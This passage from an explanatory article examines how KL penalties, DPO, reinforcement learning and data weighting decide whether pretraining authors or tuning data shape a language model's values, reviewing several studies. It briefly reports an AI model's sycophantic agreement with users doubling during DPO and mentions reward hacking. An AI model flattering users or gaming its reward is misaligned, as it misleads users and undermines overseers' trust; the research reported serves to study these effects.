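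Korbak and colleagues' main argument is about what happens without the penalty. A model that maximizes reward alone will put all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, or share it among the texts that tie for first place. They call this distribution collapse, and it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. People who agree on a poet's best poem may still want to hear her others. Korbak and colleagues cite studies of translation, summarisation and story generation in which reward training made a model's text less fluent and more repetitive.

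### When the reference outweighs the raters

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the same formula to criticise the penalty. They want a tuned model to match the raters, so that a 73 to 27 split among people becomes a 73 to 27 split in the model's replies. The KL penalty generally prevents this even when the reward model represents the raters perfectly. Here is how the savings question fares with different reference models, when 73% of raters prefer it every time:

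| Share in the reference | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 0.42 | Share at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 10% | 99.6% |
| 20% | 40% | 73% | 99.98% |
| 50% | 73% | 92% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 92% | 98% | over 99.99% |

No single β gives 73% in every row. If a developer tuned β until the model matched the raters on careers advice, the model would overshoot or undershoot them on other questions.

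In the top row at β = 1, nearly three quarters of raters prefer a reply that the tuned model almost never gives. Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme version, in which the reference model gives one of two replies a share near 0% or 100%. They sampled pairs of replies from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference model's relative probabilities were very often near 0% or 100%, while the reward model's were much more even.

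This finding probably overstates the danger to opinions. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the extremes come from length, because every extra token multiplies a reply's probability by a number below 1. A particular 40-token reply can easily be a million times less likely than a particular 20-token one, regardless of the view in either. But a view can be worded in a huge number of ways, and its overall probability is the sum of the probabilities of all those wordings. A reference model could give each long reply in favour of quitting a tiny probability, and half of its replies could still favour quitting.

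The term "preference collapse" has since acquired a second meaning. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of these methods, use it for training with no KL penalty at all, and cite Xiao and colleagues for it. Without the penalty, the model always gives the highest-scoring reply, even if only 51% of raters prefer it. Xiao and colleagues discuss that case, but they reserve the term for the penalty's effect when the reference model strongly favors some replies over others, which can suppress the preferences of a majority of raters as easily as those of a minority.

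Replacing the KL divergence with another common measure of distance doesn't remove the reference model's lean. Xiao and colleagues examine a broad family of measures called f-divergences and find that the best model still multiplies the reference's probability by a factor that depends on the reward. Within this family, only the KL divergence reproduces the raters' split when β is 1 and the reference is evenly divided.

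They worked backward to find a term that would always reproduce the split, and arrived at a bonus of −log π(y | x), which is larger for replies the model seldom gives. At 73 to 27, the savings question gets a reward of 1 plus a bonus of 0.31, and the lecture gets 0 plus 1.31. Both total 1.31, so the model gains nothing by shifting either way. This calculation doesn't involve the reference model.

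The bonus works in theory but failed on real text. For OPT-1.3B, perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable each token is, rose to about 2,344, compared with about 7 under the ordinary penalty. The model has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so nearly all possible strings are gibberish, and a bonus for rare strings rewards gibberish. Their practical version therefore applies the bonus only to replies that are reasonably likely under the reference model, and keeps a KL-style penalty for the others. The reference model no longer affects the relative weights of plausible replies, but it still determines which replies count as plausible.

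This version brought the models much closer to the reward model's preferences, though still far from a match. At β = 1, the mismatch, measured as a KL divergence, fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. In the Llama test, the average reply also grew from 108 tokens to 254, which users might not welcome.

Whether the original 60% is a bias depends on whose preferences the model should reflect. Xiao and colleagues call the reference "arguably biased since it has not been aligned". But the raters may be a few dozen contractors, while the reference carries traces of what millions of people wrote. As Xiao and colleagues acknowledge, matching the raters makes sense only for questions of opinion. If 27% of raters choose the wrong answer to an arithmetic problem, the model still shouldn't give that answer 27% of the time.

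### The same anchor in other methods

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no explicit penalty, but the reference model is part of its loss. Rearranging the formula for the best model gives the reward in terms of the two sets of probabilities:

r(x, y) = β × log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β × log Z(x)

Raheja and Pochhi explain that the last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when comparing two answers. The remaining reward gap depends only on how far the model has moved each answer's probability from the reference. DPO adjusts the model until these gaps predict the raters' choices. In the careers example, DPO at β = 1 would end at the same 60% for the lecture. *WildTrace* (2026), which reran the post-training of Olmo 3, set β to 5. At that value, the lecture would fall only from 80% to 77%.

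Those figures assume that raters disagree. If the same reply wins every time, no finite gap predicts the choices perfectly, so the loss keeps falling as the model moves away from the reference, and the model stays close only because training ends. Raheja and Pochhi make the related point that DPO enforces its KL constraint only at the optimum, not during training, which makes it easier to overfit. Some newer methods, such as SimPO, don't use a reference model.

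When Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT in 2022, reinforcement learning made the model worse at some standard tasks, such as reading comprehension and translation. They therefore added a different kind of anchor by mixing in next-token prediction updates on ordinary pretraining text during reinforcement learning. Through these updates, the people who wrote that text again influenced the model directly, not through a reference model. But the updates trained the model to predict how documents continue, and it is unclear how much that affects an assistant's advice.

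Developers can also use several reference models at once, with a share of the penalty for each. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) derives the best model for this case. It replaces the single reference in the formula with a weighted geometric mean of all the references, which multiplies their probabilities where a linear opinion pool would add them. Suppose one reference gives the savings question 40% and another, trained on different text, gives it 0.01%. With equal weights, a linear pool would give it 20%, while the geometric mean gives it 0.8% before the reward is applied. So a developer who anchored an assistant to an American model and an Indonesian one would mostly keep the answers that both make fairly likely, and lose much of what only one of them would write.

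### Which model is the reference?

The KL penalty preserves the pretraining authors' habits only to the extent that the reference model still has them, and the reference is seldom the base model. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) says developers almost always use the model after supervised fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, agrees and adds that the reference can also be a checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning.

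Standard supervised fine-tuning has no KL penalty toward the base model. It works like pretraining, but on example answers instead of web pages. Suppose the examples include a lot of practical advice and cut the loyalty lecture from 80% to 30%. With the same raters and β = 1, reinforcement learning anchored to the fine-tuned model reduces the lecture to 14%, compared with 60% if it were anchored to the base model. The penalty now keeps the model close to the choices of whoever wrote the fine-tuning examples. On subjects the examples didn't cover, the fine-tuned model may still resemble the base model, and there the penalty indirectly preserves the influence of the pretraining authors.

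In the Olmo 3 recipe, each stage of post-training starts from the model that the previous stage produced. In the last stage, any KL penalty that uses this starting model as its reference therefore helps preserve the pretraining authors' values as the earlier stages left them.

Some methods change the reference model during a single stage. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes "reference resets", in which the developer periodically replaces the reference model with the current one. In the ideal case, each reset applies the reward multiplier again, so ten rounds at β = 1 end exactly where one long run at β = 0.1 would. In the paper's experiments, resets worked better than a weaker penalty, possibly because each round keeps the model close to replies that the reward model can judge reliably. With either method, the original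 probabilities count for less and less, so the choice makes little difference to the people who wrote the pretraining text.

### Training without the penalty

Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. β is low here, and *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) cites 0.04 as a common value. In theory, even a tiny β preserves something of the reference. Dymetman gives an example in which the reference gives three correct answers probabilities of 10%, 22% and 18%, and two wrong answers 25% each. As β approaches zero, the best model's probabilities for the wrong answers approach zero, and those for the correct answers approach 20%, 44% and 36%, which are in the same proportions as before.

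Because real models can't represent every set of probabilities, a low β can favour a model that strays far from the old proportions. Dymetman compares two imperfect models. One is correct 93% of the time and stays close to the old proportions. The other is correct 98% of the time but gives a single answer 88% of the time. With these numbers, the second model scores higher once β falls below about 0.06. This may help explain why models trained this way often lose variety.

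Several recent recipes drop the penalty entirely. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, trained a Chinese base model, Qwen2.5-32B, on 17,000 mathematics problems. It argues that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning will move far from its starting point anyway, so the restriction is unnecessary. *Magistral* (2025), which describes the French company Mistral's first reasoning model, gives the same reason and adds that keeping a copy of the reference model takes too much computation. *UloRL* (2025) and *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) build on DAPO's method.

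Not everyone agrees. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) adds terms that pull the model back toward its starting point to keep its answers varied. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) calls the penalty necessary for a non-degenerate optimum. All of these recipes concern reasoning tasks, and they don't show whether the companies behind the most widely used assistants keep a penalty when training on human preferences.

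Without the penalty, other limits can still restrict how far a model moves. DAPO keeps a rule called clipping, which stops rewarding a single update for raising a token's probability by more than 28%. But the limit is relative to the model just before each update, so a token that starts at 1% can pass 50% in 16 such steps. Stopping training early is another limit. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that Gao and others compared an explicit KL penalty with simply stopping at the same distance from the starting model. They found that the penalty raised the reward model's score but not the quality of the answers by the standard that score was meant to approximate.

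Even with no penalty, the starting point matters because a model can learn only from answers it produces. DAPO draws 16 answers to each problem. An answer with a probability of 20% has a 97% chance of appearing at least once, while one with a probability of 0.1% has a 1.6% chance. The probabilities the model inherited therefore largely determine which answers the reward function scores.

Qualities the reward doesn't measure also tend to survive reinforcement learning. Magistral's reinforcement learning used only text, and the model's ability to interpret images held steady or improved. In Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues found that on tests where reinforcement learning brought no gain, a model that had been through DPO often kept its initial lead. Unwanted behavior survives as well. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that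 the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled during DPO, and that the increase persisted through the reinforcement learning that followed.

But without a penalty, nothing guarantees this. In preliminary experiments, Mistral's researchers often saw models mix English, Chinese and Russian words in a single answer after training on mathematics and code. The answers were coherent, so the reward for correctness didn't discourage the mixing, and the researchers added a small reward for staying in the user's language. A comparable drift in a model's moral outlook would be much harder to spot than mixed languages.

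## Does post-training override the authors or build on them?

The formula for the best tuned model gives weight to both the starting point and the raters, so either could dominate in practice. Researchers who tune one base model on different data tend to conclude that tuning decides a model's values, while those who tune different base models on the same data tend to conclude that pretraining does. The designs explain part of this disagreement, because an experiment can only show the influence of what it varies.

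### How quickly fine-tuning sets a model's stances

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed four base models through post-training, two from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3, each with between 3 and 8 billion parameters. They adapted 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion, from prompts written by people in 75 countries. At regular points during training, each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated whether each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%.

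SFT shifted the models' stances early in training. When the researchers tuned the smallest Llama model on WildChat, a set of real conversations with GPT-3.5, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Tuning the same base model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of task instructions, raised that probability by only 0.01 and the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. The data differed in the same way, with about 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat being neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca being supportive.

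Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, and neither has much to do with immigration. WildChat probably made the models neutral because they learned from GPT-3.5's answers, which tend to avoid taking sides.

Bhatia and colleagues then applied preference optimization to the tuned models, using two popular public datasets and three methods: DPO, SimPO (which has no reference model) and PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that developers often use for RLHF. They describe the resulting changes as minimal, but on one of the datasets, neutral answers became less likely in all nine combinations of method and topic, by between 0.05 and 0.24. Most of these shifts are much smaller than the 0.38 from SFT, but chance is unlikely to explain nine shifts in the same direction.

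The researchers suspected that the changes were small because the preferred and rejected answers in such datasets differ mostly in length, tone and style. A rater who picks the friendlier of two answers in favour of immigration does not train the model to change its position. To test this, they had another model answer each of 9,453 prompts twice, once for a position and once against it, and trained on these pairs instead. On immigration, with the "for" answers marked as preferred, the smallest Llama model's support shifted by 0.53 under DPO and 0.15 under SimPO, but not at all under PPO, which has an explicit KL penalty. When they marked the "against" answers as preferred, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposing immigration.

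According to the formula, a larger β should keep a model closer to its reference, but in their DPO runs a larger β produced larger shifts. The formula describes a model at the end of ideal training, and the runs may have stopped well short of that.

Bhatia and colleagues also cite a 2026 post by Engels and others, *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, as a sign that the pattern extends to safety. But they explicitly set pretraining aside. Their experiments show that fine-tuning can easily change a base model's stances on well-known controversies, not that it replaces everything the model learned from its authors.

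### Changing the mixture of opinions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the opinions in the tuning data more tightly. Of the Pew questions that Santurkar and colleagues had used, they kept those on which two groups of Americans typically take opposite sides. There were 200 such questions for Democrats and Republicans, 156 for college graduates and people with at most a high-school education, and 104 for evangelical Protestants and everyone else. For each pair, they built 11 tuning sets in which one group's share of the answers rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

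They then tuned three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families. Every model began with SFT, and some continued with DPO, GRPO or both. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes several answers to each prompt (eight here) and training favours those that score above the group's average. They used GRPO without a KL penalty.

Only half the questions appeared in the tuning sets, each in 25 rewordings. The table shows how much further the models leaned from an even split than their tuning data did, in percentage points, averaged over the three models and the three pairs of groups. A negative figure means the models leaned less than the data.

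| Tuning path | Questions in the tuning set | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15 | −5 |
| SFT, then DPO | +17 | −7 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +9 | −8 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | +4 | −10 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | +13 | −9 |

The amplification in the middle column is large, given that it could not average more than 25 points, because a tuning set with 90% Democratic answers leaves room for only ten more points.

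Part of the amplification comes from how the researchers scored the answers. The main score counts only the most likely option, so a model that copied a 70% Democratic mixture exactly would count as agreeing with Democrats every time, as with greedy decoding in the bypass example. When Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with the full probabilities, the amplification shrank on every path, most of all after SFT, but it didn't disappear. The models followed the mixture much more closely when they wrote out their reasoning before answering.

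### Removing a preference, and getting it back

The same researchers then asked whether further training could undo a preference. They used SFT to create 11 versions of each model, ranging from almost entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic in their answers. They then trained each version with every possible mixture in the final stage, looking for one that would bring it back to an even split. The table shows how many of each model's 11 versions no mixture could bring back.

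| Final stage | Llama | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second round of SFT | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DPO after SFT | 2 at most | 2 at most | 2 at most |
| GRPO after SFT | 2 at most | 2 at most | 2 at most |
| GRPO after SFT and DPO | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| DPO after SFT and GRPO | 3 | 7 | 0 |

A second round of SFT with a tuning set between 40% and 60% Democratic reset every version. DPO with a balanced set left the versions close to where they had started, and the extreme ones needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach an even split.

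GRPO can fail when the model gives the same answer all eight times, because the rewards then hardly differ and training has almost nothing to reinforce. DPO makes this more likely because it leaves a model very confident in its answers.

Two parts of the experiment's setup complicate the comparison in the table. In the last two rows, the middle stage used the same lopsided mixture as the first, so the final stage had to undo two rounds of training in the same direction. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was also 40 times higher for SFT than for DPO or GRPO. Developers often use smaller steps in later stages, but the results mix the effect of each method with the effect of its step size.

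More importantly, Liu and colleagues had themselves introduced the preferences that proved hard to remove, so those preferences did not come from pretraining. They could not score the base models, because these picked the first option on about 95% or more of the questions, whatever the question.

Their stability tests address more directly what lies underneath a tuned model. They tuned the Llama model further on answers that contradicted its current party preference and counted how many answers flipped. After three stages of training, models that had been Democratic from the start flipped on 28% of questions, while models that had started Republican and become Democratic flipped back on 83%. The gap was smaller after two stages, at 26% compared with 37%.

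So two models can give the same answers even though one is much easier to return to an older position. Similarly, in *Safety Pretraining*, a little unrelated tuning undid much of the ordinary model's safety training. In both cases the later training seems to have hidden an earlier tendency without removing it. If a corpus leaves tendencies in a model the way a first round of SFT does, an assistant could keep some of the corpus authors' leanings without showing them. But nobody has yet shown that a corpus does this for opinions.

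### Swapping the instruction data

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) compares two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, an older Google model. Developers had originally tuned OLMo on Tulu-2, a set of conversations, and T5 on Flan, a collection of more than a thousand language tasks. The researchers tuned each model on both datasets. They repeated each combination three times with different random seeds, because chance alone makes tuned models differ.

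They measured 32 cognitive biases, patterns in which irrelevant details sway a decision. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked a model what share of a budget to spend on something, then asked again after a question about whether it should be more than 74%. If the model gives higher figures the second time, its score is positive. Scores run from −1 to 1, and 0 means the irrelevant detail made no difference.

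The tuned models resembled others with the same base model more than those tuned on the same instruction data. On a standard measure of how well groups separate, which runs from −1 to 1, grouping by base model scored 0.104 and grouping by instruction data 0.028, barely above the 0.014 for random groups. Fully tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral from outside developers showed the same pattern.

A score of 0.104 is significant but low. On average, the bias scores of models with different base models were about 12% further apart than those of models that shared one. For instruction data, the difference was about 4%. Pretraining therefore mattered more than instruction data, but most of the variation came from neither. Some of it was chance, since a model's score on a given bias could change a lot between seeds.

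In the most interesting result, the original models moved in opposite directions on two biases after tuning. One is the certainty effect, a preference for a sure thing (say, $3,000) over a gamble with a higher expected value (an 80% chance of $4,000). The other is a form of belief bias, which means judging an argument's validity by whether its conclusion sounds true.

| Bias | OLMo base | OLMo tuned | T5 base | T5 tuned |
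|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |

The base OLMo and T5 models were almost indistinguishable on belief bias. But when the researchers swapped the instruction data, most of the OLMo models still had negative scores and most of the T5 models still had positive ones, which is the hidden kind of lean described earlier.

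*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) reported that tuned models mostly show stronger cognitive biases than their base versions. GPT-3's score on the certainty effect, for instance, was 0.00 before tuning, 0.24 in one tuned version and 0.67 in another that had also been through RLHF. The swap suggests that tuning partly brings out tendencies already present in the base model, rather than only creating new biases.

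Base models may also score near zero partly because they favor the first option. In the opinion experiments, they nearly always chose it. If the researchers vary the order of the options, a model that does this will score about zero on a test of this kind, whatever it has learned about human decisions. A score near zero may therefore mean only that the test did not detect the bias.

Rozado compared chat models with their base versions and found the base versions more politically neutral. Czolgowski and Iyasele take this as a sign that post-training plays a decisive role in models' politics. They may be right, but a base model that looks neutral on a questionnaire could still be easier to move left than right.

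The swap is a flawed test of authorship because OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as training text, so effects attributed to pretraining may not come from the corpus alone. Cognitive biases are also an odd proxy for values. Most people are prone to anchoring, so a different mix of authors wouldn't obviously produce a model with less of it.

### Love and freedom

The last of the four studies concerns the reward model, which scores responses and usually starts as an ordinary language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) asked whether those scores depend on the language model the reward model started from.

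They took ten leading reward models, all built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, and asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Because the answer is one word, they could score every token in a model's vocabulary and find the highest-scoring ones. An earlier study by the same group had put this question to two reward models from one developer, trained on the same preference data. The Gemma-based one gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama-based one to variations of "Freedom".

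Across the ten models and 54 versions of the question, the Llama-based models ranked words about personal achievement ("success", "capability") higher, and words about relationships ("friends", "family") lower, than the Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed, as expected, when the question asked for the worst thing ever. The differences were of medium size, and both groups favoured relationship words over achievement words. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models had on average five relationship words and no achievement words, while the Llama-based models had 3.7 and 2.3.

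To find the source of the difference, Christian and colleagues looked at the underlying language models. They found the same difference in the probabilities of both the tuned versions and the untuned base versions of Llama and Gemma.

They also used the formula for the best tuned model in reverse. Since tuning multiplies a model's probabilities by a factor that depends on the reward, one can treat Llama as if someone had tuned it from Gemma and work out what reward would have done it. For a word with probability p under Gemma and q under Llama, their score is

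½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

Without the first factor, tiny differences between tiny probabilities would give the most extreme scores to words that neither model would ever produce. If Gemma gave "love" a probability of 50% and Llama gave it 10%, the score would be 0.3 × −1.61, or about −0.48. For the two smallest models they examined in detail, "Freedom" had the highest score of more than 85,000 tokens, and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of the companies' tuned models, the largest of which had 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with size.

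Finally, they trained their own reward models from the 3-billion-parameter Llama and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, with identical settings and data. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed, and then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. In runs with different amounts of data, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to weaken it substantially. Other runs had less success:

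- Reward models built on Qwen, which leaned toward relationships even more than Gemma's, still differed from the others after 100,000 comparisons.
- Reward models that other researchers had built on Llama and Gemma still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, although their training method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to generate text and may preserve its leanings too.

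Christian and colleagues cite a study with a similar result, also from 2026, in which Murthy and others traced how language models trade off values during RLHF. Differences between base models narrowed during training but never disappeared.

These findings complicate the Bayesian reading of RLHF. If the reward model inherits leanings from a language model, the evidence (the reward) isn't independent of the prior (the reference model). A developer who builds both from the same base model gives the pretraining authors influence through both. Lowering β would reduce only their influence through the reference model.

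The reward models started from instruction-tuned language models, so Meta's and Google's post-training must explain some of the difference. Post-training can't explain all of the difference, because the split also appears in the base versions. It is unclear whether the rest comes from the authors. Neither company has published its corpus, so outsiders can't check whether Gemma was trained on more text about families or Llama on more about careers.

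### A possible reconciliation

These results could be consistent if tuning data determines a model's stance on the topics it covers, while the base model determines everything else. Immigration comes up in WildChat and Alpaca often enough for a model to learn a stance on it. Instruction datasets probably contain few examples that reward or punish anchoring, and raters are seldom asked to choose between love and freedom. On this account, Bhatia and colleagues measured things that tuning covers, while Itzhak and colleagues and Christian and colleagues measured things that it mostly doesn't.

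Liu and colleagues held some questions out of the tuning sets. Tuning moved the answers to those questions too, but less. On the party questions, the models ended up about 35 points from an even split when the tuning set covered a question, and 19 to 26 points when it didn't. On the education questions, the figures were 30 to 37 and 9 to 14. So the influence of tuning fades gradually as a question gets further from the examples. It also seems to carry over more to other questions when opinions go together. Someone's party tells you more about their other views than their education does, so a model can infer more from party.

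Some earlier findings fit the account less well. In Xu and colleagues' study of Supreme Court cases, OLMo's answers on subjects such as abortion, as well-known a controversy as any, tracked the pretraining corpus but did not significantly track the post-training data. One possible reason is that general tuning data contains few examples that take a position on such cases. If the same models were tuned on examples that did, they might well follow them.

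Fine-tuning can also change how a model responds on topics its examples barely cover. Models tuned on WildChat became more neutral on every topic, so they learned a general manner that extended well beyond the dataset's examples. In the experiment with planted text about companies, most of the preference for one company over its rival vanished after fine-tuning, although instruction data presumably contains little about Boeing and Airbus. The planted preference may have been easy to lose because it rested on so little text. A leaning shared by millions of authors might last longer, though the propaganda experiment can't show that.

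*Alignment Pretraining* is the best test of the second half of the account, because its models differed only in their corpus. Post-training rarely addressed the behaviour being tested, and most of the effect of the good examples survived it. The effect of the bad examples disappeared, even though post-training had addressed it no more directly.

A more accurate reconciliation would therefore treat the survival of a pretraining tendency as a matter of degree, which probably depends on how much text supports the tendency, how closely the tuning examples relate to it, and whether those examples clearly favor one side. This version has the disadvantage of being harder to refute than the simple one, but it does make a prediction that researchers could easily check. Two base models tuned on the same data should become more alike on the topics the data addresses and stay further apart on the rest.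 None of the four main studies measured both kinds of topic in the same models. Itzhak and colleagues have released the code and models for their swap, so researchers could test those models on the 550 questions from Bhatia and colleagues.

### Weak points in the evidence

Nearly all of the training experiments used models with between 2 and 11 billion parameters, far smaller than the assistants most people use. It is unclear how scale would change the results. The gap between "Freedom" and "Love" grew with model size, which suggests that inherited leanings don't fade in larger models. But the companies that make those assistants can afford much more preference data than 100,000 comparisons, and some of it may target opinions.

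The studies also share a small set of models, with Llama in all four and Qwen in three. If Llama models respond unusually to tuning, all four studies would be affected, and their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seems.

A more basic difficulty is that other models generated much of the tuning data. GPT-3.5 generated the replies in WildChat, and a Qwen model generated the contrasting answers for the preference experiment. When a model tuned on WildChat becomes neutral on immigration, its own pretraining authors may have lost influence, but the influence that replaces theirs also comes from web text, through another company's corpus, raters and rules.

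Liu and colleagues found that this kind of inheritance doesn't require any text about opinions. They had Llama models, tuned toward one group or the other, answer 5,000 questions each from three sets of ordinary tasks, including school mathematics. Then they trained smaller models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families on the answers. In every combination, the small models leaned toward the group their teacher favoured, even on opinion questions that weren't in the teacher's tuning set. A dataset of mathematics answers can therefore carry a political lean, which undermines the distinction between topics that tuning addresses and topics it leaves alone. Developers also can't assume that examples from another company's model are neutral just because they are about arithmetic.

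Open models now make it possible to follow such changes stage by stage. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares six base models from four developers with their tuned versions, and includes the checkpoints between stages for OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and the Swiss model Apertus. One line of OLMo 3 is especially useful because its developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without any SFT. Comparing its answers about immigration with those of the conventional version would show how much difference the SFT examples make. Even this wouldn't fully isolate the influence of the pretraining authors, since OLMo 3's base training already includes instructions and answers generated by other models.

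## Is there a right way to weight the authors?

Better experiments could one day show exactly how much of each author's influence survives post-training, but not how much should. Developers mostly choose mixing weights to raise benchmark scores, which is sensible but has no bearing on whose outlook a model should carry.

### Five weightings for one town

In the bypass example, Carol wrote 90 posts in favour and 30 neighbours each wrote one against. Suppose the town has 1,000 adults, 600 of whom rent their homes. Carol rents, and the 30 neighbours all own their homes. Carol and one neighbour are road engineers. When a developer asks the 31 authors for permission to use their posts, Carol and nine neighbours agree.

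| Weighting | Who counts for how much | Chance of a post in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Text volume | Each post counts once | 75% |
| One author, one vote | Each of the 31 authors counts once | 3% |
| Population | Renters' posts get 60% of the weight, owners' posts 40% | 60% |
| Expertise | Only the two engineers count, equally | 50% |
| Consent | Each post by the ten who agreed counts once | 91% |

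Now suppose a poll of all 1,000 adults finds 45% in favour. None of the weightings gives that answer, and one that did would match the poll only by luck, since 969 of the adults wrote nothing. Population weighting is meant to correct for this, but here it does so by counting Carol's view as the view of 599 renters who may disagree with her.

Consent determines only who is in the corpus. The developer still has to decide how much weight to give each person who agreed. Giving those ten authors equal weight would cut the 91% to 10%.

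### What each weighting protects

Weighting authors by how much they write helps preserve knowledge. Someone who has written 400 articles about beetles probably knows more about them than someone who mentioned one in a holiday diary, and a model trained with equal weight on both people would learn less about beetles. But weighting by volume also gives more influence to people with free time and persistence, and it invites the manufactured voters that Baum warns about.

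Giving each author one vote protects equality if the developer can tell the authors apart. Social choice theorists call a rule false-name-proof if nobody can gain by taking part under several accounts. Conitzer and colleagues point out that this property matters for internet votes but not when professors raise their hands in a meeting. The problem is extreme in a web corpus. If Carol posts each of her 90 messages under a new name, her side is back at 75%.

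Giving experts more weight protects accuracy on questions of fact. The engineers can estimate how much traffic a bypass would carry, but their training doesn't tell them whether quieter streets are worth losing a meadow. It is also hard for a program to recognise an expert. *Hubs or Fringes* (2026) selects pretraining pages by their position in the network of links between websites. That position may be a poor measure of standing, since the paper warns that commercial incentives and language demographics shape how publishers link. The paper leaves the effect on representation to later work.

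Consent protects control over one's own work, and the public seems to want it. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, asked 212 members of the public and 76 AI researchers and developers whether companies should be allowed to train on public data without the explicit consent of copyright holders. Among the public, 90% were against and 4% in favour, while 64% of the practitioners were against and 31% in favour. Loakman and Lin recruited a mostly European sample through mailing lists, social media and Reddit, so the exact figures don't describe any country's population, but the gap between the two groups is large enough to take seriously. They suggest that practitioners may find licensing burdensome and have a financial interest in faster development.

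Requiring consent excludes people who would have agreed but can't be reached, and it gives more weight to people who have already granted a permissive licence. The copyright holder may also be a publisher rather than the writer. Loakman and Lin add that platforms often claim consent through terms that ordinary users don't understand.

All five weightings serve a language with few writers poorly. Suppose a language has 2,000 speakers, and its written record consists of a linguist's dictionary and some folk tales. Weighting by volume gives it almost no share of the corpus. Weighting authors equally gives it even less, because the linguist who wrote most of the text counts once. In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, weighting exactly by population would give it about 1.5 million tokens, or roughly ten novels, which is probably too little to learn a language from. Weighting by expertise might keep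 the dictionary but drop the tales. Weighting by consent would let the community refuse, which some communities may prefer, but then the model wouldn't learn the language.

Weighting languages by their number of speakers is difficult when a language has many speakers and little text. If a language's speakers were 10% of humanity but wrote 0.1% of the available text, the developer would have to use each of its pages over a hundred times as often as other pages. The Olmo 3 team capped repetition at between four and seven times. *XDoGE* (2025) describes a compromise that sets language weights without regard to how much text exists, and tests the model during training to limit the damage from repeating small languages too often and leaving much of the large ones unused.

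The best weighting depends on the subject. Weighting by volume and expertise works for questions about beetles, while small languages need a guaranteed minimum weight that none of the five rules provides. On the bypass itself, people disagree about what matters, and it is hard to see why any weighting of the people who happened to write should settle the answer.

### Why the present weighting needs a defence

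Baum (2020) argues in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that anyone who wants an AI system to follow society's values must decide whose values count (standing), how to find out what those values are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). He was writing about systems that deliberately learn ethics from people, but pretraining involves the same decisions, even though no one states them. People have standing if they wrote something that a crawler could reach and a filter kept. The measurement is whatever they happened to write, and the aggregation rule is the weighted average that next-token prediction produces.

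Each of these is open to challenge. Carol wanted to persuade a planning committee, not govern a machine that advises strangers. Baum illustrates a measurement problem with an environmentalist who drives fast. Her values look different depending on whether one watches her drive or asks her how people should drive. Text has the same weakness, because what people post in an argument may not be what they would say if asked to help set a rule.

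Standing is the most lopsided of the three. People who wrote nothing have none, although many of them will live with the results. Baum worries that a system built on the views of present people will neglect future generations, but pretraining also gives standing to the dead. They can't revise their opinions, and probably few of them imagined their work being used this way. Luo and colleagues say that even their model trained on text up to 1913 reflects only one possible worldview of that year.

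Developers' role in weighting the authors is easy to overlook. Xu and colleagues cite the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who compares curating training data to canonising scripture, when a few religious authorities decided which texts to include. A few engineers now decide which sources count as trustworthy or harmful. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the religious authorities at least meant to settle what people should believe, while for most developers, how much influence each author gets is a side effect.

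The present weights are not necessarily bad, but they lack the justification that a vote or a deliberate decision might have given them, so any defence has to rest on their results.

### Letting other people choose the mix

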